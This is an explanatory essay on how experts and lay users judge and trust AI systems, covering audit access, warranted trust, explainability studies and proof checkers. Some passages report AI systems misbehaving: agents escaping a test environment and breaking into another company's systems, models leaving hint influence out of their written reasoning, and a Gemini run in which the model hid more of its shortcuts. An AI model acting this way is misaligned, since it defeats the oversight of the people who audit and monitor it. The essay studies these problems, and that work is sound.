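# How experts and lay users judge and trust AI systems

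## Who counts as an expert and who as a lay user

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now give advice on medical scans, loans, legal questions and computer code, and the people who receive that advice differ in how well they can judge it. Some can examine how a system works or compare its answers with what they already know about the task. Most can do neither, and rely on how the system comes across, its reputation or the word of someone who has examined it. Philosophers in social epistemology, the study of how people gain knowledge from one another, have long asked how a lay person should identify an expert and how far to follow the expert's advice. Some now ask the same about machines. Psychologists and computer scientists run experiments on when people take a system's advice and when they ignore it.

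The word "expert" is too broad here because it can refer to different kinds of knowledge. AI expertise is knowledge of how people build, train and test AI systems. Domain expertise is knowledge of the task a system serves, such as finding tumours in breast scans. Both differ from access, which is the permission and means to examine a particular system's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), training records, logs or reasoning text. A lay user lacks the expertise to check the matter at hand, so the same person can be a lay user on one question and an expert on another.

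### One tool, four people

A hypothetical tool reads mammograms, the breast X-rays clinics use to screen for cancer. For each scan it produces a few sentences of reasoning and a score from 0 to 100, and the clinic calls back every woman whose scan scores above 60. An engineer built the tool, a radiologist uses it, and a patient waits for the result. A patients' charity has also hired an outside evaluator, who is as skilled as the engineer but can only submit scans and see the tool's output.

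| Person | Has | Can check | Must take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer | AI expertise and access | What the training data contained, how often the tool erred on test scans, what happens inside it | That the doctors who labelled the training scans got them right |
| Radiologist | Domain expertise | Whether a score fits the scan and, later, whether it fits the biopsy | The vendor's error rates; that the training scans resembled this clinic's patients; that last month's update did no harm |
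| Patient | None of these | The clinic's accreditation, a second doctor's opinion, her own biopsy result | Nearly everything else, including the radiologist's opinion of the tool |
| Outside evaluator | AI expertise | How the tool responds to scans of the evaluator's choosing | That the responses come from the same tool the clinics use |

The engineer is a lay user when it comes to reading an actual scan. The radiologist's expertise is also more limited than it looks. The radiologist can easily check the tool when it flags a lump that they can see too. But when the tool gives a score of 85 to a scan that looks clean, the radiologist has to decide whether it has picked up something real, and knowing about breasts isn't enough to settle that. These are also the scans on which the tool could help most.

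*Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) calls someone like the patient a "decision subject", meaning a person whom the decision affects but who does not usually use the system directly. The patient still has choices, such as changing clinics. The researchers interviewed seven decision subjects and seven people who build AI systems, and found that trust in a system depended more on the other people involved than on the system's features. Fourteen people, some recruited through friends and colleagues, are weak evidence for a general claim, but the finding fits the patient, who knows the tool only through the radiologist.

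In the example, a cut-off lower than 60 would catch more cancers but frighten more healthy women. Somebody has to decide how many false alarms one early diagnosis is worth, and nobody is an expert on that. Fileva (2022), in *What Do Experts Know?*, describes the same problem in the lockdowns of 2020. Epidemiologists knew how the virus spread, but they had no special knowledge of the economic costs or the harm to mental health, and no special standing to weigh these against infections. Yet people took "we should lock down" as entirely expert opinion. A radiologist who recommends a cut-off is likewise giving partly a medical opinion and partly an ordinary one.

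### Skill without access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside evaluations of AI systems relied on black-box access, meaning that the evaluator can only send queries and observe outputs. When a developer gives more access, it typically does so under a private contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

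A person's job does not determine their access to an AI system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines access by what an investigator can obtain, because the same party may be able to examine the model's internals in one incident and only its outputs in the next. A regulator with excellent staff can therefore have less access than a junior employee of the developer.

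*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) recounts an exercise that shows how much limited access can hinder an audit. Teams tried to discover an objective hidden in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but the team that could only send queries did not. The paper also describes the aftermath of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

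### What there is to examine

A system's outputs are its most accessible level. Anyone can see a score of 72, but knowing whether it is right takes domain expertise or a biopsy. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least the ability to query the system, because the responses are concrete evidence and are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. That guarantee is too strong, since it holds only if the developer passes on the system's real responses and the system behaves the same way under test as in use.

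Test results summarise many outputs at once, such as the share of cancers the tool found in a set of scans with known outcomes. A patient can read such a figure, but interpreting it requires knowing which women were in the set and what the developer left out. Brundage and colleagues point out that public reports rarely give the precise conditions of a test or disclose whether the company softened its negative findings. Training data gives a deeper view of the system than test results. It could reveal, for instance, that the tool had hardly any scans of dense breast tissue to learn from, which would give the radiologist a reason to discount its scores for some women.

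Many current systems also produce written reasoning, or "chain of thought", while working toward an answer. Sources differ on which level of access this belongs to. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats it as something that may come with black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues list it under grey-box access, where an evaluator sees some of the internals but not the weights. The patient could read the tool's sentences about "an irregular margin at upper left" as easily as the engineer could, but those sentences may not describe what produced the score. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) gives several ways this could happen: the text may justify the answer after the fact, help the computation along without depicting it, or carry information in a hidden code. No leading developer publishes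 a comprehensive set of tests for this.

The model's internal computation consists of its weights and the values that pass from layer to layer as it processes a scan. Reading these takes both AI expertise and white-box access.

Goyal and colleagues tested whether deeper access to a model makes for a better audit. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each one received. In one task, the auditor estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups (women under and over fifty, say). Seeing the internals reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.03. Extra queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing network was large enough to use them. The gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an outsider with plenty of test inputs can measure it well.

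Another task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Detection was scored on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions stayed at 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. Access to the model's raw score, which is roughly what the mammogram evaluator gets, added 0.08 on average, and access to all the inner layers added about 0.11 more. So a vendor who tried to deceive the charity's evaluator would have a good chance of succeeding.

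Lie detection in four large language models, systems that produce text, gave a more mixed result. A detector with 100 transcripts and one inner layer (0.92) slightly outperformed one with 3,000 transcripts and no inner layers (0.90). But detectors with full access and the most data, which averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie in their training, fell to 0.67 on other kinds. Access let the auditor see more without giving it a general test for lying. (The models in the first two tasks were also tiny, with five input features each, so the exact figures shouldn't be carried over to a medical product.)

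Even the engineer, who can reach every level, misses some behaviour. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that users and outside researchers often observe behaviour that never appears in controlled tests. The radiologist, for example, may be the first to notice that the scores jump whenever the clinic uses its older scanner.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is a tool's ability to do what people rely on it to do. Trust is the attitude of expecting the tool to do this while accepting the risk that it will not. Reliance is acting on the tool's output, whatever one thinks of the tool.

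Trustworthiness, trust and reliance can each occur without the others. A radiologist may distrust an excellent tool because he or she once watched it miss an obvious tumour. A patient may fully trust a bad tool because the clinic is clean and the printout looks professional. Another radiologist may trust the tool but still read every scan unaided, because missing a cancer could do serious harm. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) give high stakes as one reason why trust fails to turn into reliance. They also observe that time pressure can produce behaviour that only looks like trust, as when a radiologist with eighty scans left at the end of a shift goes along with a tool despite considering it mediocre.

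There is some evidence that how much people say they trust AI does not always match how they use it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people reported trusting a system and then did not use it. It also cites a cross-cultural study whose participants trusted AI advisers on moral questions less than human ones, yet revised their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. Studies that measure trust with questionnaires can therefore reach opposite conclusions from studies that measure it through people's decisions. Many questionnaires add to the confusion by combining the question of whether a person trusts a system with the question of whether the system is reliable.

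Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting AI, because trust is a relation between persons and depends on things like good will. On their view, one can rely on a mammogram tool, as one relies on a chair, but cannot trust it. Everett and colleagues answer that people still treat AI as something they can trust, and mention participants who found "I trust the AI" natural to say and "I trust the moon" odd. This is evidence about how people talk, so it wouldn't persuade a philosopher who thinks they are talking loosely. The attitude defined above doesn't depend on who is right, because it involves only an expectation about what the tool will do. The engineer can base that expectation on an understanding of how the tool works (intrinsic trust), whereas the patient has to base it on the tool's record and other people's judgement (extrinsic trust).

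### What makes someone an expert

An influential definition, from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, makes an expert someone with more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a subject than most people have. In *Experts*, Grundmann uses a series of cases to show that this definition is inadequate. Someone who suspends judgement on almost everything has very few false beliefs but is no expert, so the definition must also require the ability to answer many questions. It needs a reference to time, because Ptolemy was an expert astronomer in his day but would not be one now. It also needs an absolute standard, because Franz Gall, who inferred character from the shape of the skull, was never an expert on that subject. Even with these changes, the definition would wrongly count Max as an expert in mathematics. He knows no mathematics, but he has many mathematical beliefs, nearly all of them true, because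 a friend who is a famous mathematician immediately answers whatever he asks.

Goldman later proposed that experts are people who can help lay people by passing on truths. Grundmann objects that some experts can't explain anything to anyone, and that a good teacher may know rather little. Requiring understanding would exclude Max, but it would also exclude Ramanujan, who saw the solutions to hard mathematical problems without having proofs. Grundmann settles on defining experts as people who have more evidence than most, reason better from it, and are good enough at this in absolute terms. Fileva does require understanding, and adds that an expert must be able to form justified beliefs without relying entirely on another expert, so a pathologist, for example, must be able to examine the tissue.

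Suppose the mammogram tool is right more often than most radiologists. If its scores count as judgements, it is an expert on Goldman's first definition, and on his later one too if patients end up with correct answers. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that it could be an expert, because expertise requires understanding, but allows that a human who properly takes up such a system may form a hybrid expert with it. Anyone who counts Ramanujan as an expert will want a further reason to exclude the tool. Whether it is an expert matters because, on Grundmann's view, recognising an expert justifies a lay person in deferring. The answer may not settle whether the tool is an authority or an instrument, however. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) treats authority as a relation to a particular person, which a source can have without being an expert, and Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts,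 and Epistemic Authority*, suggest that an AI system may be a scientific instrument and an expert at once.

The comparison with Max is more troublesome. The tool learned from radiologists' labels, as a trainee does, and it can score a scan that no radiologist has seen, whereas Max could not assess a new theorem. But its accuracy might come from a mark that one hospital's scanner prints on images from the cancer ward, in which case it would be repeating a diagnosis that somebody else had already made. At that hospital, it could be just as accurate as a tool that detects tumours, and the patient, the radiologist and quite possibly the outside evaluator would have no way to tell the two apart.

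## Trust based on how a system works and trust based on how it performs

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes intrinsic trust, which is based on how a system works, from extrinsic trust, which is based on how it performs. If the engineer looked inside the mammogram tool and found that its scores depended on a mark from one hospital's scanner, the engineer would stop trusting it, however good its record at that hospital. The patient knows only the record and would keep trusting the tool. The paper also proposes a test of whether a person's trust, of either kind, depends on the system's quality.

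### Trust in a contract

The account starts from a sociological definition of trust between people, in which A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's interest and accepts being vulnerable to what B does. Trust therefore requires risk, meaning that A thinks a bad outcome is possible and would mind if it happened. Many experiments don't test trust in this sense, because the volunteers could easily do the task alone and have nothing at stake. Jacovi and colleagues judged that only two or three of seven datasets used to study explanations of language models involved enough effort and risk for the question of trust to arise.

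Jacovi and colleagues then ask what a person trusts a system to do. They conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In one of their examples, a credit-scoring model gets half its decisions right, no better than a coin. An explanation then reveals that it is right about 90 of every 100 salaried applicants and 10 of every 100 self-employed ones. (The figures are invented for illustration.) Its accuracy hasn't changed, but a loan officer can now use it for salaried applicants and ignore or even reverse its decisions for self-employed ones. The definition seems too narrow to apply generally, because people also trust a calculator that never errs to be correct, and it has no wrong answers to separate out. But it does describe what a user needs from a system that fails on some cases, as most AI systems do.

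Correctness is one example of what Jacovi and colleagues call a contract, meaning any commitment, explicit or not, that a person expects the system to keep. Others might include not discriminating by race or not leaking private data. Trust and trustworthiness are always relative to a particular contract. The same radiologist can trust the tool to find large tumours, doubt that it finds small ones, and have no view on what the vendor does with the scans. Jacovi and colleagues want developers to state their contracts, since users will otherwise assume some that the developer never meant to keep. For example, a patient may trust the tool to find cancer when the vendor promised only that it would match the average radiologist on scans from one make of machine.

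### The causal test

On this account, trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. An experimenter could test this by measuring how much a person trusts the system, changing the system's actual quality, and measuring the trust again. A larger change in trust would mean that more of the trust was warranted.

Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a polished interface. A developer with a large budget can pay for both polish and quality, so a user who judges a model by its interface will often be right. But if the developer put a worse model behind the same interface, the user would trust it just as much. This means that the interface was causing the trust, and that the trust was unwarranted even when the model was good. The paper cites a study in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a clinical tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

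The experimenter has to change only the model. If someone cut the developer's budget instead, the interface and the model would both get worse, and the user's trust would fall along with the model's performance. The trust would look warranted, even though the user was still reacting only to the interface.

The test can show that trust responds to a tool's quality without showing that trust is at the right level. Suppose a radiologist thinks a tool misses 1 cancer in 100 when it really misses 10. An update raises the true figure to 20, and the radiologist notices some extra misses and revises the estimate to 2. The tool's decline caused the fall in trust, so at least some of that trust was warranted, but the radiologist's estimate is now further from the truth. Jacovi and colleagues note that some writers call warranted trust "calibrated", but here trust is at least partly warranted and poorly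 calibrated. Their formal definition also requires only that trust change when the model's ability changes, so trust that rises as a tool gets worse could qualify. This could happen if a tool began to miss cancers and so called back fewer women, which some patients might prefer.

### Trusting a record

Jacovi and colleagues describe extrinsic trust as trust in an evaluation. A good record supports trust only if a system must be able to keep the contract to earn that record. They give three sources for such a record: expert opinion, use after release, and test sets.

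A patient who relies on an expert's opinion of a tool needs the expert to have examined it. The expert doesn't have to trust the tool in the sense defined above, because the expert may have nothing at risk. A radiologist, for example, won't fall ill if the tool makes a mistake. Choosing which expert to believe is then a matter of trust between people, which the account doesn't cover further.

The most realistic evidence of a system's performance comes from its use after release, because those are the cases people care about. But nobody controls which cases come in, and for many of them the correct answer isn't known. A clinic learns quickly about the mammogram tool's false alarms because it follows up women whose scans score high. It doesn't biopsy women whose scans score low, so the cancers the tool missed are found later, perhaps at another hospital.

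A test set is a collection of cases with known answers. Its makers choose the cases, so they can use it to test a single contract, for instance by comparing error rates for women of different races. The result applies to a clinic only if the answers in the set are right, the cases resemble the clinic's, little has changed since, and the score measures what the contract promised. The last condition is hard to meet for fairness, because fairness has several formal measures and no system can satisfy them all.

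These sources respond very differently when an update makes the tool worse:

| What the patient's trust rests on | What happens to it after a bad update |
| --- | --- |
| The look of the clinic's app | Nothing |
| Test results from before the update | Nothing, until someone repeats the test |
| Outcomes among the clinic's own patients | It falls after months or years, if the clinic keeps count |
| The radiologist's opinion | It falls if the radiologist notices, tells the patient, and the patient listens |

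The causal test doesn't specify how long to wait before measuring trust again, and in cancer screening the result depends on the wait. Hardly anyone's trust would have changed after a week, but the trust of patients at a careful clinic might have changed after five years. Under the test, a patient's trust can also be unwarranted through no fault of her own, if the radiologist notices the extra misses and keeps quiet about them.

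### Simple models and lay users

Intrinsic trust requires that the user understand the model's true reasoning process and that this process match what the user already believes about good reasoning on the task. Jacovi and colleagues compare this to trusting a doctor more because the doctor cites respectable studies. Even a perfectly clear explanation can therefore leave the user's trust unchanged or reduce it.

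They go on to claim that a lay user can't gain intrinsic trust in a system for an expert task, even if the system is simple enough to read. They make the argument in a few lines. Spelled out, it runs:

1. A person gains intrinsic trust only by understanding the model's process and finding that it matches their own beliefs about how to reason on the task.
2. On a task that takes complex expert knowledge, a lay user has no such beliefs.
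3. Without such beliefs, there is nothing for the process to match.
4. So a lay user can't gain intrinsic trust in a model for that task. Simplifying the model doesn't help, because it only makes the process easier to understand.

They have in mind models like a small decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions. Suppose the questions in one for mammograms are, in order, whether a lump has an irregular edge, whether there is a cluster of calcium specks, and whether the woman is over fifty, with a score at the end of each branch. The patient can read the whole tree in a minute and, with the radiologist's notes, could work out her own score. She still can't say whether these are the right questions, or whether the specks should count for more than the edge, so the argument holds in this case.

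The weak point of this argument is the claim that lay users have no relevant beliefs. If the tree's first question were which hospital took the scan, the patient would suspect that something was wrong. Jacovi and colleagues allow for beliefs like this elsewhere in the paper, where they imagine a user who thinks that a model's verdict on a text shouldn't depend on the number of commas. Such beliefs can give a lay user grounds to reject a model, but not to approve one, because a tree with no silly questions may still contain the wrong ones. They can also mislead the user, since the question about the hospital might be defensible if one hospital takes all the high-risk referrals, which a radiologist would know and a patient might not.

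A lay user can check more when the contract concerns something other than accuracy. If the vendor promises that the tree doesn't use a woman's race or income, anyone who reads it can confirm that it has no question about either, though it might take some expertise to spot a question that indirectly reveals them. The conclusion applies to trust that the tool is right about cancer, but not to every promise a vendor might make about it.

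The patient could also get the beliefs she lacks from the radiologist. Once the radiologist has told her that irregular edges are a bad sign, she can check that the tree treats them as one. She has then compared the process with a standard, but she accepts that standard on the radiologist's word. The doctor who cites studies raises the same difficulty. According to Jacovi and colleagues, the listener doesn't need to understand the studies, only to see that they are respectable and support the doctor's claim. They count this as intrinsic trust, but a study's respectability is a matter of reputation. So intrinsic trust can depend partly on extrinsic trust, and the patient's depends on it heavily.

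The paper ends by suggesting that explanation is uniquely suited to giving general users intrinsic trust. This is plausible for tasks where general users have their own views, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. But it can't be true of mammograms by the paper's own argument, because general users don't have their own views on how to read them.

### Whether experts gain intrinsic trust

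Experts have the beliefs about the task that lay users lack, but they struggle to understand how a modern neural network performs it. The radiologist can read a scan but doesn't know how to interpret the network's weights. The engineer can inspect the weights, but these are numbers rather than steps that a radiologist could agree or disagree with. Researchers in explainable AI try to solve this problem with methods that produce a readable account of what a model did. Many of these methods only approximate the model, so even an engineer and a radiologist working together could approve the account without understanding the model.

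People with AI expertise can also trust such accounts too easily. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists developed unwarranted trust despite some grasp of the mathematics. *The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) directly compared people with and without a background in AI.

The participants were 96 students from an AI course at an American university and 53 online workers who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. On a short knowledge test, the students averaged 4.73 out of 5 and the workers 0.91. Each participant imagined being a space explorer trapped in a dome and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The same program generated all three robots' moves, so the robots moved identically, both when they succeeded and when they failed. For every available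 move, the program calculates a Q-value, an estimate of how useful the move will be, and picks the move with the highest one.

The robots differed only in how they commented on their actions. One gave reasons in ordinary English. Another just announced its moves ("I will move right"). The last displayed the Q-values without labeling them or showing which number went with which move.

Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and how confident they were in each robot's ability to do its task. The robot that gave reasons ranked highest. Its odds of a higher rank were 5.5 times those of the robot that announced its moves, whose odds were 2.66 times those of the robot that displayed numbers. The two groups agreed about the robot that gave reasons but not about the other two. The students' odds of ranking the numbers robot higher were 2.15 times the workers' odds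 overall, and nearly 9 times for how understandable it was. The workers' odds of ranking the announcing robot higher were about twice the students'. The students also considered the numbers robot more intelligent than the announcing one, while the workers had no clear favourite for intelligence.

It is odd that the students valued the numbers, which were close to useless. Someone who had just sat an exam on the method might guess that they were Q-values, but without labels couldn't tell which move each one referred to, let alone why one move was better than another. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), a later paper that returns to the experiment, gives a different reason for each group's misplaced trust. The students associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking, even when they couldn't fully make sense of them. The workers took their own inability to understand the numbers as a sign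 that the robot was intelligent. The researchers hadn't expected unlabelled numbers to impress either group, and they warn that a designer could show people manipulated numbers to win their trust.

The experiment comes close to a causal test. The robots' ability was the same throughout, so ability can't explain why participants had more confidence in one than in another. Participants couldn't rank robots as equal, so anyone who saw no difference had to pick a favourite. But random picks would have been spread across the robots, and the actual picks were concentrated on the same ones. Knowledge of AI is a less certain explanation for the difference between the groups, because students at one university differ from online workers in many other ways. The students were also partway through an AI course, not experienced engineers.

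Later studies address the same general point but don't repeat the experiment. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) examined how human resources managers interpreted a system that recommends job candidates. Managers who knew more about AI were more likely to feel that explanations helped them, but their actual understanding was lower, possibly because they were overconfident. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at graphics meant to explain AI decisions, sometimes with an explanation from a language model. Adding the explanation raised ratings of understanding by 0.35 and of trust by 0.26. Both ratings measure how people felt, so text that only sounded helpful could have raised them just as much.

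### Written reasoning as a view of the process

A radiologist could compare each step of a system's written reasoning with their own, but this would help them judge how the system works only if the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer.

Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B, and looking at the cases in which the model follows it. If the written reasoning never acknowledges the hint, it has left out something that affected the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran such tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both now old models. For some kinds of hint, the models acknowledged the influence only 25% of the time.

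*Lie to Me* (2026) extended the tests to several families of models and found substantial differences between them. The overall rate of acknowledgement also varied with the scoring method, from 69.7% with a language model as the judge to 82.6% with a method that relied partly on pattern matching. The methods disagreed most, by 43 percentage points, about hints that tempt a model to flatter the user. That may be because a model can mention the user's opinion politely without acknowledging that it influenced the answer, and matching words can't distinguish the two. Specialists who had the full text still got quite different answers about how faithful it was.

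In every family, models were less open about hints that applied social pressure than about hints that involved breaking a rule. The reasoning also showed awareness of hints that the final answers left out, so a user who reads only the answer learns even less. (Passing a hint test doesn't make a text faithful in general, either. A model may acknowledge the hint and misdescribe everything else.)

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why a model's reasoning might reveal more than its answer. During much of a model's training, developers reward good final answers and put no direct pressure on the reasoning that leads to them. The reasoning can therefore include things that would lower an answer's reward, such as an intention to misbehave.

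*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly extended a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of scoring well without doing the task as intended. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of words to do with shortcuts fell by 61% over the run, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

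If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, of which the model mentioned 89, there were 126 at the end, of which it mentioned 80. Someone who judged the model by how often it mentioned shortcuts would have thought it was improving, and would have trusted it more as it took more of them. But this was a small run that didn't feed into any product, and the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, so the text was worth reading.

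Models' written reasoning may become less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures this indirectly, by how capable a model is without written reasoning and how well it can control what that reasoning says. Better base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, can increase control over the text, and so can training on data from other models. OpenAI concludes that more intelligent systems will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning, although earlier in 2026 it had described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. Outsiders can also be slow to notice a change. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its written reasoning, and that nobody knew because the benchmark for measuring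 this didn't exist when the model came out.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) added a training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning helps a reader predict its output. They tested this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it helped in every case. But text can predict an answer very well without describing how the model reached it, as when a model writes a justification after the answer is already determined. The reasoning did become more relevant to the final answer, which is some evidence that the model was using it. The method gives people a better basis for predicting what a model will do, but it is less clear that it helps them understand the process.

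### A machine-checked proof

In mathematics, people can sometimes judge an AI system's result without relying on its track record or its reasoning. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that takes a statement and a proof, both in a formal language, and verifies that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps. If an AI system produces a proof in this form, anyone with a suitable computer can run the checker. The proof's validity doesn't depend on how the system found it or how often the system has failed before.

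The checker verifies that a particular formal statement follows from particular axioms, and a lay user can rely on that result as much as a mathematician can. Both have to assume that the checker's core has no relevant bugs and that nobody has added the conclusion as an axiom (the software can list the axioms a proof uses). Trust in the proof's validity also does well on the causal test, because if someone breaks a necessary step, the checker rejects the proof and everybody who relied on the checker stops trusting the proof.

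The checker can't determine whether the formal statement means what people claim it means. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Someone might formalise it as "for every number n, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than n, such that p − q is at most 2". This is wrong, because p − q is at most 2 whenever p is smaller than q, however far apart they are. The mistake is easy to miss because all primes apart from 2 are odd, and two different odd numbers are at least 2 apart, so "at most 2" seems to amount to "exactly 2".

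But the statement doesn't require p to be the larger prime. If p is 23 and q is 29, then p − q is −6, which is at most 2. Any two primes meet the condition if the smaller one is called p, so the statement follows in a few lines from Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. The checker would correctly accept the proof, but the announcement that an AI system had proved the twin prime conjecture would be wrong.

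Catching this mistake takes only school mathematics, because the whole statement fits in a sentence. A statement from current research may rest on dozens of definitions, any of which could be slightly wrong. Some notation also has a different meaning in a formal language than on paper. In Lean, 1 divided by 0 is 0, and so is 3 − 5 if the numbers are natural numbers. Checking a statement like this takes someone who knows the mathematics and can read the formal language. Two people could formalise the claim separately and use the checker to prove their versions equivalent, which would catch many slips, but someone would still have to compare one version with what mathematicians mean by the claim.

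So a lay user's trust that the proof is valid is warranted, but their trust that it proves the twin prime conjecture isn't, unless it depends on a competent person having read the statement. If someone put an easier statement under the same name, the lay user wouldn't notice. The mathematician would, even if they knew no more than the lay user about how the proof works. The statement might be a page long and the proof a hundred thousand lines, and quite possibly nobody will ever read the proof.

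### The reliabilist reply

A mathematician who accepts a proof without reading it because a proof checker passed it trusts the checker based on how it performs. Reliabilists would see nothing wrong with this. Reliabilism, which Goldman did much to develop, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain why the process is reliable.

From this point of view, the contrast between experts who understand a system and lay users who rely on its record is exaggerated, because experts mostly rely on records too. The radiologist probably couldn't explain in detail how the X-ray detector produces an image. The engineer hasn't inspected the chips that the tool runs on. Even the beliefs that the radiologist would use to judge the decision tree, such as that irregular edges suggest cancer, come from long experience of which lumps turned out to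 be malignant. Intrinsic trust would then be an indirect form of extrinsic trust, and a patient who relies on a good record would be doing what experts do, with less information.

Much of this seems right, but it is still useful to know how a system works. An engineer who discovers that the tool is reading the scanner's mark can predict that it will fail when the hospital buys a new scanner, before any failure is recorded. A reliabilist can reply that testing the tool on scans from several machines would have exposed the same fault. That is true, but someone has to think of varying the machine, and people who know how such tools go wrong are more likely to think of it.

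Reliabilism also faces the generality problem. Any single case belongs to many groups, and a process can be reliable for some of them but not others. Suppose the tool is right on 95% of all scans, 80% of scans of dense breast tissue, and 60% of dense-tissue scans from the clinic's older machine. A woman with dense tissue who is scanned on that machine belongs to all three groups. The figure for the narrowest group fits her best, but it may come from only twenty women. Narrowing the group further, to women scanned on a Tuesday, would be pointless, but knowing that requires some idea of what affects the tool's accuracy. The radiologist knows that dense tissue can hide tumours, and the engineer knows that a model trained on one type of scanner may be less accurate on another. A patient who knew neither would probably go by the 95% figure.

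## What experts and lay users count as a good answer

A figure such as 95% correct makes sense only if people agree on what a correct answer is. People mostly agree about mammograms, because a biopsy can show whether a woman had cancer. There is no test as clear for whether a chatbot gave good advice about breakfast or a quarrel between sisters.

A criterion is something that makes an answer good, and a cue is a sign that it is good. A dietitian who says that a recommended cereal should have less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar is stating a criterion. A reader who trusts the recommendation because it is long and fluent is relying on cues, since length and fluency don't make the cereal healthier. Some features can be both. A bulleted list may make the advice easier for a patient to use in the supermarket, but it may also make the advice seem more carefully prepared than it was.

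Two people can disagree about an answer because they judge it by different criteria, or because they share a criterion and only one notices that the answer fails it. A single overall rating doesn't show which reason applies.

### Criteria for diet advice and algebra help

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay users to write criteria for answers from language models. All the lay users had previously had help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each participant read three requests in one field, such as a request for weight-loss advice, and listed what a good answer should contain. They then read three answers to each request and revised their lists. Five language models did the same task.

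The experts' criteria were the most specific. For a question about Crohn's disease, a dietitian wanted a daily fluid target calculated from body weight. A lay user wanted a basic definition of the disease and its effects. A language model's criterion was "clear, actionable dietary advice" for a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's, which adds little to the question.

The paper concludes that lay users put more emphasis than experts on clarity and layout. In nutrition, the average number of criteria per person supports this for the lists people wrote before seeing any answers, but not for what they wrote afterwards:

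| Subject of the criterion | Dietitians, before | Dietitians, after | Lay users, before | Lay users, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow-up questions to the patient | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Ease of understanding | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Layout | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The dietitians seem to have taken clarity for granted until they read unclear answers. The averages are rough because each group had five people, but the zeros for safety are striking. One answer about weight loss recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, and a dietitian added a criterion to exclude both. A lay user who doesn't know that a diet can be risky won't think to exclude it.

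The language models didn't flag those diets either. After reading the answers, they mostly based their criteria on what the answers contained, which can't reveal what an answer has left out. Their criteria also tended to require more content where experts wanted less. One dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term "glycemic index", while a model's criteria required them to explain it. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, while a model's criteria required the remaining steps too. These were models from 2024 with minimal instructions, so newer ones may do better.

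Experts also seem to judge an answer in a fairly regular order, according to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026). They first consider what kind of response the question calls for, then how the answer handles the question's assumptions, then whether it meets the standards of the field, and finally whether its reasoning is sound overall. The paper adds that a novice might look at tone or length instead, but it offers this contrast as an illustration, not a finding. The paper also comes from a company that builds automated evaluators from expert judgement.

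Experts who know what makes a good answer can still find it hard to write down their criteria. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues spent 12 weeks with a team that was building a chatbot for university teachers. The teaching specialists who helped design the criteria tired of the repetitive work and struggled because they knew little about AI.

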